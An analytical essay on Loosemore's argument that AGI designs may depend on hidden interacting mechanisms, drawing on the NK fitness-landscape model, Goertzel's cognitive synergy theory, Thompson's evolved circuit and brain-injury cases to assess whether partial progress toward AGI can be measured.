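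When no original is available, the difficulty of the search depends heavily on whether partial success is detectable. Suppose a copy lacks three mechanisms, and a catalogue offers 1,000 candidates for each gap. If the system improves a little whenever one gap is filled correctly, the builder can fill the gaps one after another, and 3,000 tests will be enough. If nothing improves until all three are right, the builder may have to try all billion combinations. A search can therefore become hopeless if several ingredients help only in combination, or if the catalogue for even one of them is astronomically long.

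Loosemore assumes that there are many possible designs for a mind and no useful order in which to try them. Conway had far fewer options when he designed the Game of Life. A rule of Life's type has to settle what happens to a live cell and to an empty cell for each number of live neighbours from zero to eight. That makes 18 yes-or-no choices and 262,144 possible rules, and Conway found a good one by patiently testing rules with counters. A mind presumably involves more choices, but designers start with mechanisms that are simple or that have worked elsewhere. Loosemore must hold that these preferences are no guide at all to what a mind needs, which is the strongest claim in his argument, and he gives no evidence for it.

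HighLife, the variant of Life with one extra rule for births, shows that a missing ingredient can be easy to find. As a copy of Life, it gets 17 of the 18 choices right but is useless for most large patterns. Someone could repair it in at most 18 tests by reversing one choice at a time.

### A map from mechanisms to behaviour

In June 2011, Loosemore described the danger more precisely in comments under Goertzel and Wigmore's blog post *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (2011). He asked readers to imagine two spaces. Each point in the first is a design, meaning a complete choice of mechanisms, and each point in the second is a behaviour. A function B maps each design x to its behaviour B(x).

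Suppose a builder has a design x that works badly and wants the slightly better behaviour B(y), which a design y would produce. If the map is smooth in this region, y is close to x, and a series of small adjustments will reach it. Loosemore believed that the map also contains local "extreme pathologies", where y is very far from x even though the two behaviours are similar. There, programmers make no progress by adjusting the design, whether by hand or by machine, and nobody knows why. He expected these pathologies to be common.

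The map from mechanisms to behaviour can be rough in two ways. A small change to the mechanisms can cause a large change in behaviour, as with HighLife or a torch without its battery. A small improvement in behaviour can also require a large change to the mechanisms. The argument requires both kinds of roughness in the tidied-up copy, so that a small omission removes most of its intelligence and no short series of improvements can restore it.

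Loosemore also used the map to defend his third option. He proposed that through trial and error evolution had found a region where the map is relatively smooth, around the design of the human brain. Researchers who start there can hope their adjustments will not run into a trap.

A reasonable argument supports this. Evolution proceeds mostly by small inherited changes, so a series of small changes must have led to the human brain, with a working animal at every step. Designs slightly different from ours have therefore worked nearly as well as ours, many times over. But this is evidence only about the path our ancestors took. A designer who makes every concept precise and removes the competition between units is changing the design in a way that evolution may never have tried.

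### The NK model

In the late 1980s, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman developed a model that quantifies this kind of roughness. He wanted to know how well evolution by small steps works when genes affect one another, but the model also applies to any other design with interacting parts.

A design has N parts, and each part is in one of two states, so there are 2^N possible designs. Each part contributes a score between 0 and 1, which depends on its own state and on the states of K other parts. For every combination of those K + 1 states, the model draws the contribution at random. The quality F of a design x is the average of the contributions:

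F(x) = (1/N) × [f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_N(x)]

A searcher changes one part at a time and keeps the change only if F rises. The search ends at a *local peak*, a design that no single change can improve.

If K = 0, no part affects any other. Each part has a better state and a worse one, and the searcher can set them one by one, so there is exactly one peak and every uphill route leads to it.

If K = N − 1, every part affects every other. Changing one part redraws all N contributions, so each of the 2^N designs has an independent random score. A design is a local peak if it beats the N neighbours that differ from it in one part. Each of these N + 1 designs is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that a given design is a local peak is 1/(N + 1), and the expected number of local peaks is 2^N/(N + 1). For N = 20, that is 1,048,576/21, or about 49,900.

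The middle column of the table below adds a case between the extremes. The twenty parts form four blocks of five, and each part depends on the other four in its block but on nothing outside it. The scores are approximate averages over many random versions of the model.

| Twenty parts | Independent (K = 0) | Four blocks of five (K = 4) | Fully tangled (K = 19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions redrawn by one change | 1 | 5 | 20 |
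| Expected number of local peaks | 1 | about 810 | about 49,900 |
| Score of the best design | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Score of an average local peak | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Best design with one part changed | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The last row is a small example of the tidied-up copy. A design picked at random scores 0.50 on average. A design with nineteen of its twenty parts right loses almost nothing if the parts are independent. If they are fully tangled, it does no better than a random design, and nobody could tell from its score that it was one change away from the best possible design.

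In the fully tangled model, a searcher who starts from a random design usually gets stuck at a local peak within a handful of changes, and that peak is seldom a good one. But a builder who is only one part away from the best design can succeed, because there are just twenty single changes to try. The search is hard for people who start far from the best design, so Loosemore must also assume that a tidied-up copy is far from it, either because tidying changes many parts at once or because each part has far more than two possible states.

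Several of the model's assumptions make it rougher than a real design space is likely to be. It draws contributions at random, so two states of a part have unrelated effects, whereas many real mechanisms respond gradually to a slightly stronger connection or a longer delay. Its search also uses only the total score. Engineers can look inside a failing system to see which part caused the problem, change several parts together, and add new ones. Adding a twenty-first part may improve a design that no change to its existing twenty would improve.

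Limited interaction helps even more. In the block model, a designer who knows where the blocks are can test all 32 settings of each block while leaving the others alone. This takes 128 tests and is certain to find the best of more than a million designs. The example puts numbers on Herbert Simon's point about nearly decomposable systems. Kauffman also found that when K is small, around two, the highest peaks tend to lie near one another, so finding a fairly good design helps locate better ones. This clustering disappears as K grows.

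In other respects, the model may make the search too easy. Almost every design in it scores near a half, so a searcher who is not already on a peak always has some way up. In the concept-builder story, designs without the hidden ingredient may all perform about equally badly, which would leave a searcher with no direction to follow. The model also has nothing like Loosemore's smooth region around the human brain, because its landscape is, on average, equally rough everywhere.

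The NK model shows that enough interaction between parts produces traps, even if there is nothing mysterious about the parts themselves. Whether there is enough interaction depends on K, and Loosemore doesn't estimate anything like K for a mind.

### Whether tuning can rescue a design

Goertzel agreed with much of this. In an exchange on the AGI list before the concept-builder story, he accepted that an AGI would probably be too complex for people to set all its parameters from outside, but he thought a well-built system could tune itself.

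Self-tuning appears to lead to a regress, because a component that tunes another must itself be tuned by something that may be just as complex. Goertzel answered that a tuner only has to be slightly less complex than the component it tunes, so a chain of tuners could end with one simple enough for a person to set. He said that Novamente, his AGI design at the time, did not literally contain such a chain but relied on the same logic in many places. He called his argument conceptual and admitted that not every complex system has a simpler tuner. He also pointed out that Loosemore had no proof that an AGI could not be built from parts that do have simpler tuners.

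Loosemore replied with two imaginary designs. In the first, the system stores a number with each statement to show how true it is, so that "I like cats" might have the value 0.9. In the second, the symbols contain quantities that nobody can interpret, and a truth value appears only when the system applies an operation to a whole group of connected symbols. If the first design stopped working as it grew, and only designs of the second kind worked, tuning could not fix the problem. It could change 0.9 to 0.8, but it could never turn the first design into one of the second kind.

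James Ratcliff, another member of the list, thought the two designs were closer than Loosemore suggested. He said a realistic version of the first would usually calculate the 0.9 from other facts, such as that the speaker once said "I like cats" (1.0) and likes a particular cat called Rosemary (0.8). Both designs would also have to revise the result if the speaker turned out to dislike a cat called Ganji. Ratcliff added that nobody had shown whether either kind of system could work at the scale an AGI would need.

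His reply can be taken further. A programmer could begin with stored truth values, then calculate some of them from supporting facts, then calculate all of them, and finally stop storing them. Each step is small, and the system might keep working throughout. So how far apart two designs are depends partly on which intermediate designs people have thought of. Loosemore is still right that adjusting numbers inside a fixed architecture would never produce these changes, but we can infer little from his example about the limits of redesign.

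Edward Porter also defended Goertzel's approach. He admired Copycat, a program that solves analogies between strings of letters by combining random exploration with pressures that steer it towards sensible answers. Porter imagined a much larger system guided by millions of memories of past successes and failures. These memories would let the system have strange new thoughts fairly often and give it the common sense to judge which ones to act on.

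Loosemore answered that Porter had confused two processes. In one, a learning system builds new mechanisms within its existing design. In the other, the designers try different designs and see what each one does. He thought a project needed both in parallel, and that success at the first could not replace the second. The distinction still applies to neural networks, where gradient descent, which adjusts the network's numbers by following the local slope, works within an architecture that people usually chose beforehand.

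By 2011 the two men were closer to agreement. In the comments under Goertzel and Wigmore's post, Loosemore said that he and Goertzel probably agreed about the importance of tuning. Goertzel believed that careful and creative analysis could produce designs that work, and that people and programs would then have to tune the parameters by experiment. He described Loosemore as less optimistic about working out a design and more optimistic about tools for tuning very flexible ones. Goertzel thought the mapping was Loosemore's clearest explanation yet of the complex systems problem, and encouraged him to write it up.

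Goertzel and Loosemore's remaining disagreement was about how rough the map of possible designs is. In the NK model, careful analysis lets a project start from a promising design instead of a random one. This helps greatly when there are few interactions, because good designs lie near better ones and tuning can reach them. With many interactions the advantage disappears, and a promising design is as likely as any other to be next to a dead end. Goertzel's method requires few interactions, but Loosemore expected many wherever a project departed from the human design.

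Loosemore also said that he expected this sensitivity inside the modules of an AGI as well as between them, and Goertzel agreed that most of the modules in OpenCog, his later design, had some. This makes modular design less reassuring. A designer can test every setting of a module with five two-state parts, but a module with a hundred has about 10^30 settings. Dividing a mind into modules then helps only if some method other than exhaustive testing works within each one.

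Neither of them had an observed case of a working system depending on a part that looked useless, although one already existed in electronics.

### Thompson's evolved circuit

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, described the experiment in 1996 in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. He used a chip that a user can rewire by loading a string of bits. It had 64 rows of 64 cells, and Thompson used a ten-by-ten corner, which took 1,800 bits to specify. He wanted a circuit that could tell a signal repeating 1,000 times a second from one repeating 10,000 times a second, holding its output steady at one voltage for the first and at another for the second.

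The task is easy with a clock, because a circuit can count the ticks between pulses, but Thompson provided no clock. A signal crosses one of the chip's cells in a few billionths of a second, so a hundred cells had to measure intervals many thousands of times longer than their own delays.

Thompson evolved the circuit rather than designing it. He started with 50 random strings of bits, loaded each one onto the real chip and scored how well the resulting circuit separated the two signals. Then he bred a new generation from the better strings, with some random mutation, and repeated the process. After about 3,500 generations the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and by about generation 4,100 the last stray pulses had gone.

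To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at constant values and checked whether the circuit still worked. Most of the hundred made no difference. But some of the cells the circuit needed had no connected path through which they could influence the output. Holding most of these constant did only slight damage, such as stray pulses or a short delay before the output switched. Holding one of them constant did severe damage, even though no other cell took its result as an input. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their immediate neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

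This is a hidden ingredient in almost exactly Loosemore's sense. An engineer who redrew the circuit from its wiring diagram would have left out the disconnected cells, and the tidied-up copy would have performed worse than the original. A simulation of the chip's logic would also have failed, because those cells do nothing in the logic.

The circuit had come to rely on small physical differences between one piece of silicon and another, which the string of bits did not record. When Thompson loaded the same string into a different ten-by-ten block of the same chip, the circuit did not work as well, although the two blocks were nominally identical. The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C it was exposed to while evolving, and deteriorated outside it.

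However, when Thompson let evolution continue on the copy in the new block, perfect behaviour returned within about a hundred generations, whereas the first search had needed thousands. So a nearly exact copy was a good starting point for tuning, as Loosemore's third option predicts. The comparison doesn't test the second option, because Thompson had kept every cell, including the ones that seemed useless.

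The circuit gives less support to the claim that hidden ingredients can't be found. Thompson found the circuit's hidden ingredients without any theory of what they did. He had a working original and could interfere with its cells, which the observer in the concept-builder story neglected to do. Even after finding them, he could only guess at the physical mechanism, so a builder may be able to identify a necessary part long before anyone can explain it.

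The task itself also didn't require a strange design. An engineer who is allowed to use a clock can build a tidy circuit that separates the two signals and works on any chip of the same type. Thompson's circuit needed its disconnected cells, but other circuits can tell the frequencies apart without them. Loosemore's most serious possibility is that intelligence has no clean version at all. Thompson's circuit can't support that possibility, because its task does have a clean version.

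Some of the fragility also arose because Thompson scored every candidate on the same block of one chip, so circuits could rely on its peculiarities without penalty. Thompson and Paul Layzell later evolved circuits for the same task while testing them on several chips under varied conditions, and obtained one that worked across all of them. Brain evolution is more like the later experiment, since genes have to build a working brain in many different bodies, from slightly different materials each time. A brain may still depend on mechanisms that look like noise, but it can't depend on many that fail whenever the details change.

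## When most of the parts achieve almost nothing

An AGI system is incomplete for most of its development. Goertzel and Wigmore argued in 2011 that such a system may be nearly useless, even if every finished part is right and the builders know exactly which parts are missing. Their argument rests on cognitive synergy, Goertzel's idea that different mental processes help one another solve problems that each would get stuck on alone. It doesn't require a hidden ingredient.

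### How two processes help each other

Goertzel's OpenCog project stores a system's knowledge in one large network of nodes and links, and several programs work on that network. One of them, the pattern miner, looks for recurring arrangements and extends small patterns into larger ones. Another, Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), draws conclusions from the network and gives each one a probability. For both programs, the number of possibilities grows faster than any computer can check them.

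Suppose PLN is searching for a conclusion six steps away and has ten possible moves at each step, which gives a million routes. If the pattern miner searches the record of PLN's earlier inferences, it may find that only two of the ten moves tend to help in problems of this kind, which leaves 64 routes. The miner can get stuck too, for instance when a pattern has thousands of possible extensions and simple counting favours none of them. PLN can then take the pattern as a premise and use the rest of the system's knowledge to estimate which extensions are likely to hold.

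Those numbers are invented, but OpenCog's developers did work on making the pattern miner and PLN help each other. In *Pattern mining from PLN inference histories*, Goertzel (2017) sketched two examples of what the miner might find in PLN's records. His colleague Nil Geisweiller supplied about 500 inferences for a trial run, but warned that they would contain no useful pattern and that the run was "just an exercise at this point". By January 2018, Geisweiller was building inference into the miner, according to *inference sketching as a means of inference control* (Goertzel, 2018).

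Goertzel, Geisweiller and colleagues (2015), in *Speculative scientific inference via synergetic combination of probabilistic logic*, applied a different pair of processes to real data. They used MOSES, a program that evolves small programs, to find patterns in measurements of gene activity. PLN then generalised the patterns by looking the genes up in a catalogue of biological categories. Humans have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and these form more than a trillion groups of three, so a search through them needs as much guidance as possible. In this case study, however, inference extends what the search has already found, and full synergy would also require it to guide the next search.

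*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) adds that the processes must have access to each other's internal states. This requirement distinguishes synergy from a collection of separate tools, because a program that can only receive finished answers can't help another that has stopped partway through a problem.

### What the formal model adds

Goertzel put these ideas into mathematical form in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017). A process is *stuck* if it has no step available that would probably succeed and would probably bring the system much closer to its goals. The model measures this on a scale from 0 to 1, by looking for the most promising pattern P that the process could bring about:

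stuck = 1 − max over P of [g(P) × c(P) × e(P) × d(P)]

Here g(P) is how well the system tends to achieve its goals in near futures that contain P, and e(P) is the estimated probability that the process can produce P with the resources it has. c(P) and d(P) are the system's confidence in g(P) and e(P), respectively. If the best pattern has g = 0.9, c = 0.8, e = 0.5 and d = 0.9, the product is about 0.32, and the process is stuck to a degree of 0.68.

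Two processes have synergy if, in many situations, exactly one of them is stuck. Suppose each gets stuck 40 per cent of the time. If they always get stuck together, having both is no better than having one. If they never do, then 80 per cent of the time one is stuck while the other can help.

This measure counts opportunities for help, which is not the same as help. A chess program and a weather model are seldom stuck on the same problem, but neither can rescue the other. Goertzel therefore conjectures that synergetic processes have internal languages that are different but cheap to translate into one another. If the languages were identical, the processes would fail in the same places, and if they had nothing in common, neither could use the other's unfinished work. Help is worthwhile when a detour through process B costs much less than process A would spend alone:

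cost(translate A to B) + cost(step in B) + cost(translate B to A) ≪ cost(step in A)

In the paper's example, a system has inferred that Bob is nice and needs to find out whether he is helpful. It could infer this directly, but it may take less computation to translate the first conclusion into a form that evolutionary learning can use, let that process find the answer, and translate the answer back. The paper applies the same idea to people. When someone stops thinking about a problem and the answer later comes to mind, the problem may have passed from working memory through long-term memory and back.

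Goertzel has not proved these conjectures, and he called his own application of the model to OpenCog "hand-wavy". But builders could apply the definitions to a prototype by switching off one process and measuring how much more often the others get stuck.

Under these definitions, synergy between pairs of processes is also not enough for the 2011 argument. Two processes that help each other should achieve more together than apart, so synergy between pairs ought to produce visible gains early in a project. An unfinished system will be nearly useless only if its existing processes can't help one another much until several more arrive. The model also allows for the synergy among three or more processes that Goertzel and Wigmore need. Three processes have three-way synergy if the system would often get stuck using any two of them but seldom using all three, and the definition extends to larger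 groups.

### Ten components and one extra assumption

Goertzel and Wigmore imagine a human-level AGI with ten critical components. With only eight of them in place, the system is dramatically impaired, and with six or seven it may hardly be able to do anything. The list of ten is only an illustration, and they expect that many different sets of components could lead to AGI. They think the same loss of ability could occur in a system with continuously varying quantities instead of separate components. They call a property of a whole system *tricky* if it depends sensitively on the details of the system's construction, and they suspect that general intelligence is tricky whenever computing power is limited.

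Partial progress may still be measurable even if most of the parts together achieve almost nothing. Suppose that on some test a system with six components scores 2 out of 100, one with eight scores 20 and the finished system scores 100. The scores rise slowly at first, but they rank the systems correctly, so the team can use them to track progress. This no longer works if a simple program written just for the test scores 60, because a high score then doesn't indicate that a system is close to general intelligence.

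So Goertzel and Wigmore also assume that, for any given task, some system much simpler than any six of the ten components does the task much better than those six do together. They call the combined hypothesis *tricky cognitive synergy*, and it implies that special-purpose programs will beat an unfinished AGI on any single test. The extra assumption would imply this even if the contributions of the ten components simply added up. Synergy is mainly a reason to believe the assumption, because it explains why six components would do so badly.

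The other reason they give is that a component that has to cooperate with many others is harder to build than one that works alone. In OpenCog, they had found that preparing a process for tight integration usually took more work than preparing a similar one to run by itself. Special-purpose programs have won on some tasks. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else without substantial reprogramming. It's much less obvious that such a program exists for every task. One proposed test asks a robot to go into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Goertzel and Wigmore report that some researchers think only a system well on its way to AGI could pass tests like this, while others expect a narrow program to manage. They say nobody can settle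 the matter without a lot of people trying hard for a long time.

The assumption also permits a different simple program for each task, so it doesn't say that one would win on all tasks at once. In an email discussion that Goertzel copied under the post, Russell Wallace proposed testing AGI systems on many tasks together. Goertzel objected that different ways of weighting the tasks would favour different systems. In a separate reply to an anonymous reader, he wrote that a bundle of special-purpose programs would match or beat an AGI on an average of narrow tasks until the AGI was rather advanced, but that a wide range of dissimilar tasks, kept secret beforehand, might work. The argument therefore rules out tests that builders can prepare for, but it doesn't show that performance can't measure progress at all.

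Goertzel made another concession in the same reply. He said that people working within one approach can measure their progress if they trust the approach. But he thought it was difficult to find a measure based only on what the system accomplishes, without assumptions about how it works inside. Loosemore suggested demanding a history of how each system had learned its skills. Goertzel replied that a programmer could build in the finished skills and have the system reveal them step by step.

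Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind write in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that no clear framework exists for measuring this progress, and propose one based on human cognitive abilities. Evaluators would test each ability on tasks held back from the developers, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, and compare the results, according to Google's accompanying announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*. Holding the tasks back deals with Goertzel's worry about preparation. But if the tricky synergy hypothesis is right, a system one component short of success could score poorly on every ability, and its scores would not show how close it was.

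Goertzel predicted that, on a test of secret and varied tasks, most AGI programs would do very poorly until they reached a critical level of internal completeness. Their abilities would then jump, and steady progress would follow. He called this the "AGI Sputnik Moment". His prediction concerns systems assembled from cooperating components, so the performance of general-purpose language models is only indirect evidence about it.

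### A small model of the jump

The table below compares three invented rules for how performance could depend on ten components. It is only an illustration and does not estimate anything about real minds.

| Components in place | Contributions add up | Each missing component leaves a tenth | Each task needs three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% | 70% |
| 8 | 80% | 1% | 47% |
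| 7 | 70% | 0.1% | 29% |
| 6 | 60% | 0.01% | 17% |

If ten components contribute equally and their contributions add up, eight of them give 80 per cent of full performance. If the contributions multiply, and each missing component multiplies performance by 0.1, eight components give 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. Adding the tenth component then raises performance from 10 to 100 per cent, the kind of jump Goertzel predicted.

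In the multiplying model, every component improves performance tenfold, including the early ones. A test sensitive enough to tell 0.1 per cent from 1 per cent would show regular progress, so the jump depends partly on how coarse the test is. It also depends on how much performance each missing component removes. If each one halved performance instead of cutting it to a tenth, eight of the ten components would give 25 per cent of full performance. Nobody has measured the size of this effect for a mind.

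In the last column, each task needs a particular three of the ten components and is impossible without all three. Every possible trio is equally common, so a system with eight components can do 56 of the 120 kinds of task. Each component is indispensable to the tasks that use it, but performance doesn't jump suddenly as components are added, because different tasks use different components. A system with most of the components would achieve almost nothing only if nearly every task needed nearly all of them. Goertzel and Wigmore don't argue for this separately, and it's the part of their argument that most needs evidence.

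In all three versions, the builders know which components are missing, and the clear remedy is to add them. The builders of a tidied-up copy have included every component on their list, but the system still doesn't work.

If Loosemore is right that trickiness also lies inside the components, the two situations are harder to tell apart. Suppose all ten components are present, but each works at 80 per cent of its proper level. If their contributions multiply, the whole reaches 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent, almost exactly what it would reach with nine perfect components and one missing. The team can't tell from the score whether it built several components slightly wrong or left out one that nobody thought of.

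Adams and colleagues repeat a warning from the cognitive architecture researchers John Laird and Robert Wray that an architecture which meets some of the requirements for AGI may be impossible to extend so that it meets all of them.

### Two thirds of a brain

Goertzel and Wigmore compare an unfinished AGI to two thirds of a human brain, which they say may not be much use. But some people live with much less than a whole brain.

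Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. In 2004 Margaret Pulsifer and colleagues reported on 71 such children. Of the 53 whose IQ they could compare before and after the operation, 34 had scores that changed by less than 15 points. Many of the children scored low both times, but for most of them losing the hemisphere made little difference. In 2022 Michael Granovetter and colleagues tested 40 people who had undergone this surgery in childhood. These patients recognised words and faces with an average accuracy of over 80 per cent, somewhat lower than that of people with two hemispheres.

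The size of a fraction of the brain also depends on whether one measures mass or counts neurons. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, makes up about a tenth of the brain's mass but contains roughly four fifths of its neurons. In 2015 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman born without a cerebellum. She had learned to walk and talk late, walked unsteadily and slurred her speech slightly, but she was married and had a child.

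So a large fraction of a brain can be very useful. This refutes the analogy if "two thirds" refers to the amount of tissue, but it's a weaker test of the ten components, because the two hemispheres are near duplicates and a person with one still has a copy of almost every kind of part. Disease had usually damaged the other hemisphere before surgeons removed it, so the healthy one had time to take over. Adult brains are much less able to do this. In 1966 the psychologist Aaron Smith described a man of 47 who lost nearly all his speech when surgeons removed his left hemisphere because of a tumour, although he still understood a good deal.

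Injuries that destroy one kind of part on both sides of the brain come closer to removing a component. In the best-known case, a 1953 operation for epilepsy removed much of the hippocampus, which is needed for new memories, from both halves of Henry Molaison's brain. He could no longer form lasting memories of events, yet his IQ two years later was 112, slightly higher than before. If nearly every task had needed the missing part, his score would have fallen sharply. But he could never live independently afterward, presumably because ordinary adult life uses more of the mind at once than an IQ test does. His case looks much more like the last column of the table than the multiplying column.

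Molaison had already acquired his knowledge with a complete brain, whereas an unfinished AGI has never been complete. A closer comparison may be three young people whom Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described in 1997. All three had suffered damage to the hippocampus on both sides early in life, one of them at birth, and had severely impaired memory for everyday events. They still attended ordinary schools, and their language, literacy and factual knowledge were in the low-average to average range.

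Other small brain injuries do disable the whole system. In 2016, David Fischer and colleagues compared 36 people with brainstem damage, 12 of whom had fallen into a coma. The damage included one small area of the upper brainstem in 10 of those 12, but in only one of the 24 who stayed conscious. A system missing such a part would score close to zero on everything. But the area seems to keep the rest of the brain awake, much as a power supply keeps a computer running, so builders would easily notice if they had left out a part like it.

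Tom Michael, who worked in neuropsychological assessment, commented under Goertzel and Wigmore's post that cognitive synergy was familiar to him from people with brain injuries. Damage to any of several areas can impair working memory, because they have to work together, and planning depends on many processes in the same way. He could reliably measure a patient's trouble with planning, but found it very hard to tell which process had failed. This supports the idea that complex abilities need several parts at once, but not that little else remains when one of them fails, since neuropsychologists can distinguish these conditions only because patients lose some abilities and keep others.

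### The objection from evolution

Every ancestor of the human brain belonged to a working animal, so the brain's parts can't all have been useless until the last one arrived. Natural selection would not have favored useless parts.

One reply is that parts can change their function. Two of the bones that carry sound through the human middle ear were once part of the jaw joint in the ancestors of mammals. They were useful throughout, first for chewing and later for hearing. Someone who looked only at a modern ear might think each bone would have been pointless without the others. A part of the brain could likewise have done one job for millions of years before it took on a new one that needs many parts at once.

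Parts can also become indispensable after they arrive. The geneticist Hermann Muller pointed out in 1918 that a new feature may begin as an improvement and become essential as the rest of the organism changes to rely on it. This seems to have happened to some extent with the cerebral cortex. Swedish researchers reported in 1976 that cats whose cortex they had removed in infancy could walk, groom themselves and find food. But in people, a stroke that destroys the motor areas of the cortex can permanently paralyse one side of the body. So even if a finished brain fails without some part, earlier brains may have worked without it.

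Both replies explain how a brain could come to depend on all of its parts, but they don't show that an unfinished mind must be useless. In the histories they describe, every intermediate stage worked. Goertzel and Wigmore can answer that those stages were complete brains, not unfinished human ones. The parts of a chimpanzee's brain evolved to work with one another, whereas an engineer who builds eight components of a ten-component plan has no guarantee that the eight will work together. This answer is fair, but it also suggests that it would be better to build a series of simpler complete systems than one large incomplete one.

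Evolution counts more directly against the extra assumption. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and if simpler special-purpose nervous systems had been better at everything, selection should have eliminated partly general ones that use more energy. The assumption could still hold, because an animal has to handle many tasks with one brain, so a partly general animal could lose to some specialist at every task and still do well overall. But a life of unforeseen problems resembles Goertzel's proposed test of secret and varied tasks, and partly general animals have long done reasonably well at it. This is hard to reconcile with his prediction that partly general systems will do very poorly before the jump.

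One reader of the 2011 post saw the large gap in intelligence between humans and other primates as a sign of a jump. The gap is real, but human brains have nearly all the same major parts as other primates' brains, in different proportions, so it's poor evidence that humans gained a last missing component.

### A project with nothing to show

Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that AGI developers shouldn't worry much about producing compelling intermediate results. The two were building an AGI themselves, so a critic could accuse them of making an excuse for having no such results.

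They anticipated this charge and wrote that they would love to have a rigorous test of partial progress, not least to persuade sceptics and funders, and would celebrate if anybody found one. They enjoyed producing exciting intermediate results where a project allowed it. They presented their argument as qualitative and acknowledged that it proved nothing.

There is no reason to doubt their sincerity, but it doesn't solve the problem, because a project on the verge of a jump and a project that will never work both produce poor results. If the argument is right, poor results are only weak evidence against a project, but they aren't evidence for it either, so a funder would need another reason to back one unimpressive project over another. Measurements of synergy inside the system could provide one. If a team could show that its components often get one another unstuck, and that this happens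 more often as it adds components, outsiders would have reason to be patient even while the whole system performed badly. In 2017 Goertzel thought there was clearly significant synergy between OpenCog's two methods of forming new concepts, but *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* acknowledges that nobody had yet studied it systematically.

OpenCog has since abandoned several of the components. Its project page lists PLN, the system for directing attention and the original version of MOSES among abandoned experiments that validated some design ideas but "turned out to be unworkable". The shared network of nodes and links is still in use, and other developers are continuing with Hyperon, the successor system. This doesn't refute tricky synergy, because nobody ever assembled all the components and the jump never had a chance to occur. But developers who expect little from an unfinished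 system will find it hard to notice early that one of its components is unworkable.

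## How close a copy of the mind or brain must be

Loosemore's remedy for the complex systems problem, the third of the options he gave the builder of a tidied-up copy, is to start from the human design and explore the designs around it by experiment. This is attractive because evolution has already found a region of workable designs there, so the builder doesn't have to guess which components will work or whether they will fit together.

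### Comparing designs by the hundred

In 2007 Loosemore called this kind of research *theoretical psychology*. Researchers would propose local mechanisms for a mind, vary them systematically, run each version and record how the whole system behaves. Even if the global-local disconnect prevents them from deriving the link between mechanisms and behaviour, they can still measure it.

He had described the equipment on SL4 two years earlier. He wanted software that would let someone who was not a hacker build 100 designs with different local mechanisms, give them all the same data about an environment, and compare their internal dynamics and behaviour, all within a week, then do the same with another hundred the next week. Wilson replied that people can't invent and enter designs that fast unless the designs are very simple, which makes the search coarse, or very similar, which makes it a slow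 search of an enormous space.

Wilson also thought that researchers had been doing this kind of work for at least two decades. One of his examples was John Holland's classifier systems, in which many simple rules compete for the right to act by bidding, rather like the fighting concept-builders in Loosemore's story. Loosemore answered that nobody had systematically varied the local mechanisms of *complete* AGI systems to find stable ones.

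In 2006 Loosemore wrote that designers can't be certain what they will get until they have built a complete working version that grows up while interacting with a real environment. Building complete versions greatly increases the resources the proposal needs. If growing up takes a year, a laboratory that starts a hundred designs a week will have 5,200 of them growing at once by the end of the first year. It could test small, short-lived versions instead, but Loosemore had criticised others for trusting that kind of test.

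In *The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto*, Loosemore (2013) later applied the idea to the study of human minds. He argues that human cognition is almost certainly a partial complex system, and that psychologists who look for the best model of each ability separately will never arrive at a unified theory. Suppose two models of memory score 9 and 7 out of 10 on memory experiments, and two models of reading get the same scores on reading experiments. If the two best models need incompatible mechanisms, the only workable theory of both abilities may combine the two that scored 7, which researchers would have discarded if they kept only the best model of each ability.

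The *Manifesto* therefore proposes that psychologists build *generators*, each of which produces many models as its parameters vary. A *framework*, a prototype of a unified theory, would organise the generators. Researchers would then use *constraint relaxation* to look for models that fit together. This is a process of mutual adjustment in which many requirements influence the result at once and none is absolute. The work would need a new class of software tools.

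Loosemore has sketched the framework he works on. Its basic units, which he calls atoms, can be created and destroyed like processes on a computer network, and they interact by elaborate versions of the rules that govern simple neural networks. They spontaneously search for configurations of minimum "energy" that describe the world. Energy in such networks measures how badly the pieces fit together, and Loosemore's systems minimise more than one kind at once.

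As evidence that the method works, Loosemore said in 2007 that the few earlier attempts at something similar had quickly produced impressive results. The connectionism of the 1980s, which modelled thought with networks of simple units, best fits this description, and his own framework builds on it.

People who glimpse a letter for a fraction of a second identify it better inside a word than alone, and they also do well with letters in pronounceable non-words such as MAVE. In 1981, James McClelland and David Rumelhart published a network model of these findings, with units for the strokes of letters, for letters in each position, and for 1,179 four-letter words. Consistent units excited one another, and inconsistent units inhibited one another. When the network received MAVE, the units for HAVE, GAVE and SAVE became partly active and strengthened the letters they shared with MAVE. This gave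 letters in pronounceable non-words an advantage in the network too, although nobody had given it a rule about pronunciation.

This shows that people can discover useful behaviour by running plausible mechanisms and observing what they do. But recognising four-letter words is a narrow task, and Loosemore had said that designers can learn little about a whole mind from success on narrow tasks. People also remember a few successes, but nobody has counted the networks that did nothing interesting, so the method's failure rate is unknown.

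### The missing measure

A *partial emulation* of a mind, such as the tidied-up copy, reproduces some mechanisms and omits or simplifies others. Loosemore recommends staying "as close as possible" to the human design, but his argument includes no way to measure closeness and no point at which a copy is close enough for tuning to succeed. He can therefore always explain a failed copy by saying that it wasn't close enough.

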